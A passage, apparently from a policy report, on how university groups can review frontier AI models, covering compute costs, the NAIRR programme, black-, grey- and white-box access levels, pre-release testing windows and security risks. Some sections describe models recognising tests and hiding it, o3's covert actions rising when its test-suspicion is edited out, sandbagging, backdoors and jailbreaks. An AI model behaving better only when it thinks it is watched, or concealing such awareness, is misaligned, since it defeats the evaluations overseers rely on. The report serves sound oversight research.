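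Gundlach and colleagues also measured how these costs change, using benchmark results and prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year. The best models cost more to run even as each token gets cheaper because they keep getting larger and reasoning for longer, which takes more computing per question.

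The second trend applies to anyone who reviews frontier models. If the $15,000 test followed these rates, a year later it would cost $1,500 to $3,000 on a model as good as today's best, and $45,000 to $270,000 on the new best one. The $270,000 figure is uncertain, because only five to seven models on each benchmark had ever held the record. The analysis also leaves out the newest agent benchmarks, which Gundlach and colleagues think are becoming prohibitively expensive. They say that such costs have helped private firms like Artificial Analysis take over work that academics might otherwise have done.

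For now, an ordinary research grant can cover a single test of this kind, and developers sometimes give researchers free API credits. A group that wants to test every new frontier model several times a year needs a much larger budget and would have to expect it to grow.

### Running an open-weight model

Reviewers who need only a model's answers can buy API access to many open-weight models from hosting companies. They need to run the model themselves if they want to study its internals or alter it. The first obstacle is GPU memory, which has to hold all the model's parameters (its individual weights).

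A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,050 GB. The A100s and H100s in these surveys hold 80 GB each, so the model needs at least fourteen, not counting working memory for the text being processed. Four of these GPUs hold 320 GB, less than a third of the model.

Some open-weight models are smaller. gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, and OpenAI compressed most of them to about half a byte each. The model fits on one 80 GB GPU, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The table compares the two models on the GPUs that academics commonly use, at the prices Khandelwal and colleagues quote. It counts only the memory for the parameters.

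| GPU | Memory | Price | Needed for gpt-oss-120b | Needed for the 1,050 GB model | Price of the GPUs for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $1,300 | 3 | 44 | $57,200 |
| A6000 | 48 GB | $4,800 | 2 | 22 | $105,600 |
| A100 | 80 GB | $19,000 | 1 | 14 | $266,000 |
| H100 | 80 GB | $30,000 | 1 | 14 | $420,000 |

The cheap option in the first row is impractical. Its 44 GPUs would need six of the servers that Khandelwal and colleagues priced, which hold up to eight each, and the model would run slowly because the servers would constantly have to exchange data. Even fourteen A100s need two linked servers, which many university clusters can't provide. One survey respondent complained that without such links it was hard to fit any model above 7 billion parameters.

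Compressing the larger model to 4.25 bits per parameter, the precision OpenAI used for most of gpt-oss, would shrink it to about 560 GB, small enough to fit on one server with eight 80 GB GPUs. But compressing a finished model can change its behaviour, so a reviewer would have to check that the compressed version still behaves like the one people use. OpenAI avoided this problem by training gpt-oss in its compressed form.

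A review also needs the machines only for a short time. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that an eight-A100 server costs about $160,000 to buy, or about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. At the five-year rate, two servers would cost about $5,000 for a week, although a one-week rental would probably cost more per hour. A typical group's own hardware can't run a very large model, but a group that can rent two servers or borrow time on a public machine can.

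### Fine-tuning a model to find its worst case

Academics often fine-tune models. In the 2024 survey, 70 to 80% of respondents used GPUs for purposes such as fine-tuning, running models and training small ones. The amount of computing a fine-tuning test needs depends on the claim it has to support.

A group needs only one success to show that an attacker could make a model dangerous. If a few days on four GPUs are enough to remove a model's refusals, the small budget makes the finding more alarming. Showing that no plausible attacker could do it requires trying at least as hard as the best-equipped attacker would, so a failed attempt on four GPUs is weak evidence of safety.

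OpenAI needed the second kind of claim before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time. OpenAI's own spending may have differed, but the assumed budget gives the scale. At the five-year cloud rate, $1 million buys about 540,000 hours on an A100. A group with four A100s would need more than 15 years to run that many hours.

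OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then used reinforcement learning to make the model better at biology, with a web browser and data from human experts, and at hacking, with practice challenges. Outside researchers would have needed more than money to repeat this, because both steps used the internal training software behind OpenAI's own reasoning models, which outsiders do not have.

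Because of these demands, OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method instead of repeating the experiments. It thought independent tests probably would not have revealed much about the worst case. That reasoning is sound, since a weaker attempt by outsiders might well have failed and made the model look safer than it was.

The methodology review itself needed almost no computing. The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois. They read an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with the researchers. According to METR (2025), OpenAI also shared transcripts from tests of o4-mini, an earlier model given the same kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations.

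Some of the recommendations concerned the main safety conclusion. Reviewers don't need a GPU to notice that such a conclusion depends heavily on one test. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. METR therefore thought that this one test could largely decide whether OpenAI classed a model as dangerous, and recommended further checks on it. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected one.

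The reviewers depended on OpenAI to do the work, and could recommend only changes it could make within 14 business days. METR asked for graphs showing how scores change when the model gets more computing per question. OpenAI reported adding them for both biology and hacking, but METR found them for only one evaluation in the published paper. METR also asked for clear criteria for the danger threshold. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them. With its own copy of the fine-tuned model, METR could have made the graphs itself, but more computing would not have revealed the thresholds.

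### Training a model from scratch

OpenAI used 2.1 million H100-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which was not even its best model at the time. The same training would take 60 years on four H100s. University groups can train much smaller models. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short trial runs that four A100s could train a model with 1 billion parameters in 18 days, and one with 6.9 billion in 170 days.

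Reviewers seldom need to train anything, because the model they are reviewing already exists. The main exception is a question about causes, such as whether a certain reward during training makes a model more deceptive. To answer it directly, researchers have to train one model with the reward and one without. A university can do this with small models, although the result may not carry over to a frontier model.

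### What computing rules out

A typical university group can't train a frontier model, and it can't do the worst-case fine-tuning needed to argue that an open-weight model is safe to release. Only the lack of fine-tuning seriously limits its reviewing. More GPUs would not fully solve this problem unless a developer also shared its training software. Until then, the group can review the developer's method, since computing isn't the limit on that work.

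Academic groups can run even the largest open-weight models if they can rent or borrow a second server. For API tests, money mainly limits how many models a group can cover and how often it can repeat a test. This constraint is the most likely to tighten. If the cost of running the best models keeps at least tripling each year, tests that an ordinary grant covers in 2026 may need a dedicated budget by 2028.

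## National research computing programmes

In the United States, a university group that needs two linked servers for a few weeks can apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) instead of buying or renting them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the country's academic research, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. Successful applicants receive an allocation, a fixed amount of computing time on a shared machine that a public body or company already runs.

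The pilot reached more than 400 research teams and educators in its first 18 months, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025). Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, puts the total at about 900 after two and a half years. Some of these are teachers who wanted computers for a course. NSF counts more than 800 research projects.

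### What the partners contribute

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) owns very little, and most of the government's share consists of supercomputers that universities and national laboratories were already running. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), by two staff members who train applicants at Internet2, a nonprofit that provides networks to American universities, lists among others five systems with a total of 1,360 H100s. This is an improvement on 2024, when few academics could use an H100, but NAIRR's users share some of the machines with scientists from other fields.

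The private partners mostly give credits. NSF lists $30 million in support from Nvidia, including $24 million of computing, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. Another partner pledged a million GPU-hours. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* says some resources may leave the pilot once projects have claimed them, and by September 2025 the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause.

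A few of the partners on NSF's list offer access to models. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and societal impacts. The full amount would pay for about 66 agent tests at $15,000 each, which is a lot for one group but modest for a whole country. Anthropic offered API access to ten researchers working on climate change. Meta offered to collaborate on research into its open-weight Llama models. None of the listed partners offers the weights of a closed model.

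### From proposal to computing time

The lead researcher on an application and everyone else who will use the machine must work at an eligible organisation in the United States. They do not have to be American citizens, although some federal facilities require citizenship. The proposal can be at most three pages long and sets out the scientific goal, the amount of computing the team needs, the help it wants from the machine's staff and the team's experience.

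At least two reviewers read each proposal, in rounds held about once a month. A committee matches the successful proposals to machines and may reduce the amount requested or substitute another machine. Once the team has its accounts, it submits jobs to a queue, and each job starts when enough of the machine is free. The lead researcher sends short progress reports and a final report.

Since 2025, applicants can also take a faster route meant for trying out a machine:

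| | Start-up request | Full request |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Online form, with an optional one-page document | Three-page proposal and a CV |
| Decision | Within two weeks | Within three months |
| Project length | Up to three months | Up to twelve months |
| Resources | One, with a capped amount | One or more, in the amount the proposal justifies |

In either case, the team may need another one to three weeks to get set up on the machine.

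Reviewers pay close attention to the arithmetic. Michael and Middelkoop describe a request for 18,000 hours on servers with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants cited earlier experiments that took 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours but didn't show how they got from those figures to 72,000. In a request that Michael and Middelkoop call excellent, the applicants started from a measured 500 GPU-hours per training run, estimated that they needed 200 runs, and arrived at 50,000 GPU-hours plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip. Michael and Middelkoop also call a request for $16,000 of GPT-4o tokens excellent, although the prices it lists add up to a monthly bill $40 higher than the one it gives.

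These are teaching examples, so they show what reviewers accept rather than what a typical team receives. Actual awards can be smaller. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* mentions 5,000 hours on the Lonestar supercomputer for the group of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

With an allocation of 50,000 GPU-hours, a group could run a model with about a trillion parameters on sixteen H100s for more than 18 weeks, using 2,688 GPU-hours a week. The allocation would not be enough to repeat OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning on the assumed attacker's budget, which would buy at least 540,000 A100-hours. Delta, a machine at the University of Illinois, could supply that many only by giving all 400 of its A100s to one project for eight weeks, which a committee with other applicants to satisfy is unlikely to approve.

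### Whether the time arrives soon enough

A full request can take almost four months from submission to the first job, and a start-up request about five weeks. Outside evaluators often get two weeks' notice or less of a pre-release test, so a group that applies for computing time only after a developer contacts it will get that time too late for the release with either type of request.

However, pre-release tests usually run on the developer's computers, so the delay matters more for open-weight models. Nobody sets the group a deadline for testing these, but its findings are more useful in the first weeks after a release than six months later, when people have already built products on the model.

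NAIRR's rules discourage groups from applying in advance and holding computing hours until a model appears, because applicants are supposed to submit a request only when they are ready to use the machine immediately. Applicants also have to predict what they will need. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, describe this as a handicap for AI researchers in general, because their methods change during experiments.

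Reviewers are probably better placed than most AI researchers to meet the second requirement. A group that runs the same tests on every new model can measure the computing hours it needs to test one model and multiply that by the number of models it expects in a year. But it can't predict when those models will arrive, and an allocation provides hours without reserving time on a machine. Participants in the NSF workshop considered queues on national machines unreliable, especially just before conference deadlines, and wanted some guarantee of service. A reviewer with only days to finish needs such a guarantee even more. NAIRR could help by setting aside a small share of its hours for urgent reviews.

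Setting up software also slows a group's first use of a new machine. Gil and Jha report that many groups run their own small clusters, which graduate students maintain, and that moving the software to a national machine means learning a new system, which many decide isn't worth the effort. A reviewing group could do this work early with a start-up allocation, which exists partly so that teams can build their software environment and measure their costs. The group would then at least have a working harness when the next large open-weight model came out.

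### Conditions that fit research better than reviewing

Under the instructions for the NAIRR Pilot's first call, all results had to be open and publishable, and applicants were to leave proprietary information out of their proposals. The Pilot's website lists each project's lead researcher, title and abstract. Research on public models can easily meet these conditions, but a confidential review of an unreleased model cannot, even if a developer were willing to put its weights on a public machine.

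The matching committee includes a representative of every organisation that provides resources, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so a group that wants to look for faults in a company's model may have to reveal its plans to that company. Applicants can ask to stay hidden from non-government partners, but only if they request government-funded resources alone. A group that wants to use OpenAI's credits to test OpenAI's models does not have this option. OpenAI may well behave properly, but an outside reviewer should not depend on the goodwill of the company it is reviewing. Paying for the API from an ordinary grant would be better.

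### Who pays for the machines

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September 2026, NSF instead awarded $35 million over five years for a NAIRR Operations Center, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Their job is to build a single national portal, coordinate resource providers, train and support users, and gradually take over suitable functions from the pilot.

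In its call for bids, NSF ruled out spending this money on buying or operating the machines that researchers will use, on research by the centre itself, or on competitions to choose new resources. The $35 million would have bought nearly 1,170 H100s at $30,000 each, not far short of the 1,360 that the pilot could already offer. The centre will cost an average of $7 million a year and will not directly add any GPU-hours.

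The centre could still be useful. Many of the complaints at the NSF workshop were about how hard the machines are to find, learn and rely on, and a better portal and more support staff could solve some of these problems. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

Money for computers comes from other parts of the budget. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $81.45 million to continue building the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a national supercomputing project that the Texas centre leads. NSF has also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, which will widen access to computing and data. The operations centre will coordinate with the hubs but is funded separately.

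Even taken together, these announcements don't establish that NAIRR's funding rose sharply in 2026. In its budget plan for the 2026 fiscal year, NSF promised only to "continue to support" the pilot. NSF's regular appropriation for 2026 was $310 million, or 3%, lower than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*. The 2027 request includes $655.23 million for AI, but this covers research, education and infrastructure of every kind. Requests are also a poor guide to spending, since Congress gave NSF more than twice what the president had asked for in 2026. NAIRR's users may have had more GPU-hours available in 2026, but these budget figures aren't enough to confirm it.

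### Who gets the time

The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the pilot's first awards in May 2024. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reports that reviewers had approved 50 projects, but there were not enough resources for all of them.

According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, researchers at R1 universities (the most research-intensive class in the United States) made up about 71% of users of NSF's shared computing resources between 2014 and 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate NAIRR, which aims to give access regardless of an institution's size or type and may spread its time more evenly. NAIRR's most direct predecessor, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions and offers both small, quick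 allocations and large competitive ones. NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027.

The concentration is partly because R1 universities do a great deal of the country's research. But Gil and Jha also found that many AI researchers don't know what national resources exist or are uncomfortable competing for them, and that smaller universities lack people who could coach applicants. If the aim is to increase the number of groups that can review a model, extra hours help most at these smaller universities, since a group with a good campus cluster would gain less from the same allocation.

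The share of computing time that goes to testing models is harder to determine. Announcements from NSF and the Department of Energy mention AI safety alongside deepfake detection and medical diagnosis, without giving the share of any of them. One of NSF's examples is a project that evaluates compressed language models, which is directly useful to reviewers who have to compress a very large model to fit it on their server.

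NAIRR's stated priorities have moved away from safety. The first call favoured "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and listed testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems as its first aim. A later call, reproduced in the University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research*, lists AI methods for scientific discovery first. By September 2025, interpretability, security and trust shared one of six focus areas with scientific discovery. Bruch reports that the new operations centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House initiative to speed up science with AI.

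A reviewing group can still apply. Michael and Middelkoop list benchmarking existing models "for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project, and NSF still counts trust and security among NAIRR's goals. But fit with the focus areas is one of the selection criteria, and a proposal to test a chatbot for dangerous abilities now competes with proposals to discover drugs and materials.

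### What public machines can and cannot open

A researcher with an allocation can load any open-weight model that fits on the machine, read its internals and fine-tune it. For these models, NAIRR largely removes the computing obstacle, except for worst-case fine-tuning on the scale of OpenAI's. It does not provide the same access to closed models, and Gil and Jha note that having only API access limits the research academics can do. OpenAI's credits let a group run more queries, but with the same access to the model as any other customer.

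An extra 50,000 GPU-hours would give the hypothetical group of eight researchers enough computing for fifteen reviews a year instead of ten. But if the group had permission to test only one unreleased model, it would still complete only one review. If it reviewed only open-weight models, it would need no permission, but it would still have only enough staff for four reviews a year.

A poorer group with four GPUs would gain more from the same allocation. Its GPUs, running all year, supply about 35,000 GPU-hours, enough for three reviews of 10,000 hours each. With the allocation, it would have enough computing for eight reviews, though its eight researchers could do only four. More importantly, it could spend a few weeks testing a trillion-parameter model, which its own GPUs cannot hold.

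An allocation of computing time also does not cover salaries, so groups need a grant or other income to employ the people who use it. That income has become less certain in the United States. Government Executive reports that NSF began terminating large numbers of grants in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection, which had been one of the themes in NAIRR's first round.

Defenders of public computing can reply that reviewers learn much of their craft on open-weight models, even if they later apply it to closed ones. This argument is strong for ordinary engineering. A trial on an open-weight model, using some allocated hours, might have exposed the leaking harness in Princeton's leaderboard before the team bought any tokens from a developer. Such trials might also expose faults in scoring code, log analysis and estimates of how many runs a test needs. Participants in the NSF workshop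 wanted large shared machines for work that included analysing finished models and probing them with queries.

Practice on open-weight models also makes researchers better at reviewing methodology. Anyone who has fine-tuned gpt-oss on a public machine, even on a small scale, will have a better idea of which choices in OpenAI's own fine-tuning could have hidden a danger. University groups could gain this experience without a developer's permission and publish what they learned.

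Open-weight models are less useful for developing tests at the edge of what models can do. If an open-weight model fails in the first hour of a six-day task, a group learns little about how its harness would perform on the sixth day, or about the ways a stronger model might cheat. Results from an open-weight model also don't establish whether a closed model has the same weakness. A group could spend a year developing an excellent white-box test on public machines and still be unable to run it on the models that worry people most, because only the developer can grant the necessary access.

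## Access to weights, internals and unreleased models

Even plenty of computing time doesn't give a university group access to a closed model. Developers have so far given access mostly to government institutes and specialist organisations, and universities can do less about this obstacle on their own than about any other. But there are several kinds of access, and few reviews need all of them.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time a reviewer gets. A developer can provide a lot of one and little of the others. External reviewers of OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss got unpublished information but no copy of the fine-tuned model. A customer of a public API can test the model for months but knows almost nothing about how the developer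 built it.

Access to a model, information about it and time to review it don't fully make up for one another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave) is very hard to find by sending prompts, even for a reviewer who has the whole training set. A shortage of time can also make information useless, since a reviewer with three days can't read much documentation.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three into access levels, which they think match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Each row of the table adds to the row above it.

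| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Prompts and outputs, chain of thought, training checkpoints, versions without safety training or with filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, fine-tuning on any data, the filters' responses | The developer's test methods and settings | At least 20 business days |
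| AL3 (white-box) | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Gradients show how the model's output would change if those numbers, or the weights, changed slightly. The filters are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

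University groups that test closed models usually work below AL1, using the public version with its safeguards on and a cap on the number of queries. Even specialist evaluators often get less time than AL1 specifies. Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days, and the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got a week.

### What each level lets a reviewer find

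When a public model refuses to explain how to culture a virus, a customer can't tell whether it lacks the information or is withholding it. A reviewer at AL1 can ask a version without safety training, switch off the filters and read the chain of thought. This access gives a much better idea of the most the model can do, and it is enough to find obvious dangers and many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training).

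But a reviewer at AL1 still works by trying inputs and looking at outputs. Stephen Casper of MIT and colleagues argued in 2024 that this black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises the objections. Reviewers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their choices reflect their own assumptions about what might go wrong. They may also misjudge what caused an output because they don't know how the developer designed the model. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors.

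AL2 makes rare answers easier to find. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question once in 1,000 attempts. A black-box reviewer who asks 500 times will probably never see it, but a reviewer with token probabilities can read the chance of that answer from a single query. This works less well on long agent tasks, where a model can succeed in many different ways. Fine-tuning is the more useful part of AL2 for these tasks, because it can bring out abilities and habits that safety training has suppressed.

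The case for AL3 rests largely on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test and behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A reviewer who relied on the unedited rate of 13.2% would have underestimated covert actions by nearly half. Ordinary black-box access doesn't allow such editing.

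Editing a model's written reasoning doesn't help if the model never writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of evaluation awareness in the activations of Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. A different technique for translating activations into text gave 16%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo wants developers to give outside evaluators the same controls.

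Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in getting more access. Its figures also come from developers' own work or from a joint project with a developer. They are good evidence that reviewers miss something when they see only outputs, but weaker evidence that an outsider with the same access would read the activations correctly. A pattern that appears in test-like prompts may reflect another feature of those prompts, such as artificial-sounding text.

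Universities are not the only reviewers without AL3 access. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model as of January 2026. Even METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, which began in October, falls short of AL3.

Universities haven't made it easy for developers to help them, either. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager of Oxford studied what access outside researchers need. They treated sampling from a model, inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it as separate kinds of access. But Hurel and colleagues report that Bucknall and Trager found "little clarity" about which functions researchers would find most useful. A developer is more likely to build a tool for outside researchers if they can say which test they would run with it.

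### Working to the developer's timetable

Access to unreleased models also comes with a deadline. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing times that developers and evaluators have published, so it omits reviews whose length nobody disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research and the author, miclchen, spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong.

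| Model | Release | Reviewer | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week |
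| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Apollo got its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments would take significant time to develop. Apollo's team specialises in such tests and works on them full-time, so a university group that needs more than a week isn't necessarily slow.

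Three working days leave very little time to fix mistakes. If a test needs 5,000 one-hour runs and the group can do 100 at a time, the runs take 50 hours. There are 57 hours between 9 a.m. on Monday and 6 p.m. on Wednesday, which leaves seven for setting up, reading the logs and writing the report. If the harness has a fault like the one Princeton's team found after paying for its runs, the group doesn't have time to start again. Charnock and colleagues say that reviewers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and can often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

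Teaching makes this harder. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, when most academics have no classes, but it began work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, during the autumn term. UK AISI also got Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 22) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 13) during that term. A professor can't cancel two weeks of lectures because a developer has moved a release forward, and doctoral students have their own courses and teaching.

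But the whole group doesn't have to stop work. A short window requires a test harness that already runs and two or three people with no fixed commitments that week. A group of eight could manage this a few times a year, though not for every major developer, if it rotated the duty and kept its tests working between releases. If everyone in a group teaches, it probably shouldn't accept three-day reviews and would do better to write the test in advance for a body such as AISI to run.

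Longer access periods would help academics more than other reviewers. If developers routinely allowed the 20 business days in the EU's code, a group could fit the work around a teaching timetable and repeat a test that failed. However, a longer review can delay a developer's release and takes up the time of the employees who supervise it. The model may also change so much in a month that the group is testing an outdated version.

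### The security objection

Developers also worry about what outsiders might steal, leak or break. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, produced an Access–Risk Matrix that rates the risks that different kinds of access to closed models could create. They drew on 39 experts and three workshops held in late 2025, with support from Google. A "high" rating means that the access is a main way to carry out an attack, "medium" that it makes an attack considerably easier, and "low" that it contributes only a little. The table gives some of the ratings, with a dash where the matrix has none.

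| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |

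Even queries carry some risk, because a competitor can send a model huge numbers of them and train a copy on the answers, as OpenAI suspects the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing. But every paying customer can send queries, so a university group that tests a public model adds almost nothing to this risk. The last row matters for universities because it covers the documents a methodology reviewer reads. An attacker could learn from a leaked test report which safeguards are weak.

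The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and they say some of the threats are hypothetical. The most relevant real case is LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Meta could not take it back.

The LLaMA leak is a strong argument against sending researchers copies of the weights, but a much weaker one against letting them run tests on weights that stay with the developer. It also doesn't show that universities are worse at keeping secrets than other organisations. The report's other examples include a former Google employee, whom American prosecutors accuse of stealing details of its AI data centres, and a contractor that left a folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models open to anyone.

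### What this means for a campus

It is nonetheless hard to keep information secret at a university. RUSI's report covers outside evaluators in general, so applying it to universities takes some inference.

Campus buildings and networks are open by design, and people come and go every year. If a doctoral student leaves and her account on a developer's system stays active, anyone who gets her password can log in. In the matrix, lingering access is a high risk when the account can change a model's internals. The developer can easily fix this by setting every account to expire on the last day of the review.

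Shared machines are a more serious problem. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) give two examples of leaks that require little or no malice: an evaluator stores login details carelessly, or a misconfigured test environment exposes one project's data to users from another. Both could easily happen on a cluster that graduate students maintain and much of a department uses. A national machine has professional staff, but it also has many more users. To hold closed weights, a university would need a separate, locked-down system, and few groups could justify one for a handful of reviews a year.

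The hardest question is how to screen foreign students. Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups among the main actors behind model theft, and they recommend security screening for evaluators' staff. None of the controls they list excludes people by nationality, but a developer could interpret "screening" that way, especially for students from China. Nationality is a crude test of whether someone will steal a model, and a university might reasonably refuse to screen its students by it. If the university agreed and three of the eight researchers in the hypothetical group could not pass, the group would have 60 person-months a year for confidential work instead of 96, enough for two reviews instead of four. Those three researchers could still work on open-weight models.

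RUSI's report proposes a division of labour that is encouraging for universities. The developer would be responsible for every technical control, such as restricting data exports and isolating the model. Evaluators would share responsibility for procedures and contracts, which include training staff, storing transcripts safely and closing accounts. A university can do these things without rebuilding its network, as long as the model never leaves the developer's machines.

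### Bringing the reviewer to the model

The simplest way to arrange this is to test on the developer's premises. In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but considered it unfeasible at the time, mainly because governments might object to foreign inspectors and no international body existed to settle the matter. They thought voluntary visits could work in the meantime, and the embedded evaluators of 2026 suggest they were right. On-site work avoids the weaknesses of campus networks, but it takes people away from the university for weeks or months. A professor with a lecture course usually can't spend four months in San Francisco, though a postdoctoral researcher may be able to.

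Controlled interfaces, often called structured access, let reviewers work remotely. The model runs on the developer's servers, and the reviewer sends instructions through an extended API. She might request the activations at one layer while the model reads a set of prompts, or tell the server to suppress a pattern and generate the answer again. The server carries out only the operations the developer allows, logs them and returns the results. Tlaie and Farrell call the fullest version "de facto white-box" access, because the reviewer can run any procedure on the model but can't copy it. They cite the National Deep Inference Fabric and the NNsight tool as evidence that some of the technology already exists.

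Such an interface can still leak information about the model. Researchers have worked out details of a commercial model's architecture from the token probabilities it returned, and activations reveal more. The developer can limit the number and precision of the results a reviewer gets, though tight limits would also make some tests impossible. Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. That seems right, and some of AL3 may be within reach too. If a developer has already built a tool to suppress evaluation awareness for its own tests, giving outsiders access to it should take far less work than building it did.

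A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer's hardware whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. In principle, a reviewer could use one to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test questions. This would help academics who write benchmarks, since a developer can't train on questions it hasn't seen. But in 2025 Tlaie and Farrell didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters, and Charnock and colleagues note that the developer and the reviewer still have to be online at the same time. For now, a controlled interface is more practical for a university.

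All these methods still require the developer's consent and staff time. Each new outside team needs contracts, accounts and someone to answer its questions. A developer with few people to spare will probably prefer METR, which comes back for model after model, to a university group that wants to do one review. Universities could reduce this work by applying jointly or using a standard agreement.

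### Open-weight models as substitutes

An open-weight model gives reviewers the same access to the model as AL3, with no time limit. They may not get the information that comes with AL3, because a developer can publish weights and say little about the training data. White-box methods have so far proved useful mainly on open models, where researchers have used them to find harmful behaviour, vulnerabilities and possible sandbagging that output tests had missed.

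Open-weight models lag behind the closed models they stand in for. If the lag is about four months and a closed model first shows a dangerous ability in January, researchers can study the same level of ability in an open model in May. By then the developer may have released a newer model. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and Opus 4.6 only ten weeks later. Work on open models will therefore usually come too late to inform the closed model's release decision. It can still be ready by the time the ability becomes available to people who can remove every safeguard, which is arguably when the danger is greatest.

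Whether results from open models carry over to closed ones depends on the kind of result. A probe is a small program that researchers train to recognise something, such as deception, in a model's activations. Because the internals of two models differ, a probe trained on one won't work on the other. The training method may carry over, but somebody has to repeat the training on the closed model. A jailbreak that works on an open model may fail against a commercial product, because the product also has filters outside the weights. Apollo Research expects stronger models to be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. If so, a method that catches a four-month-old model doing this may miss it in a current one.

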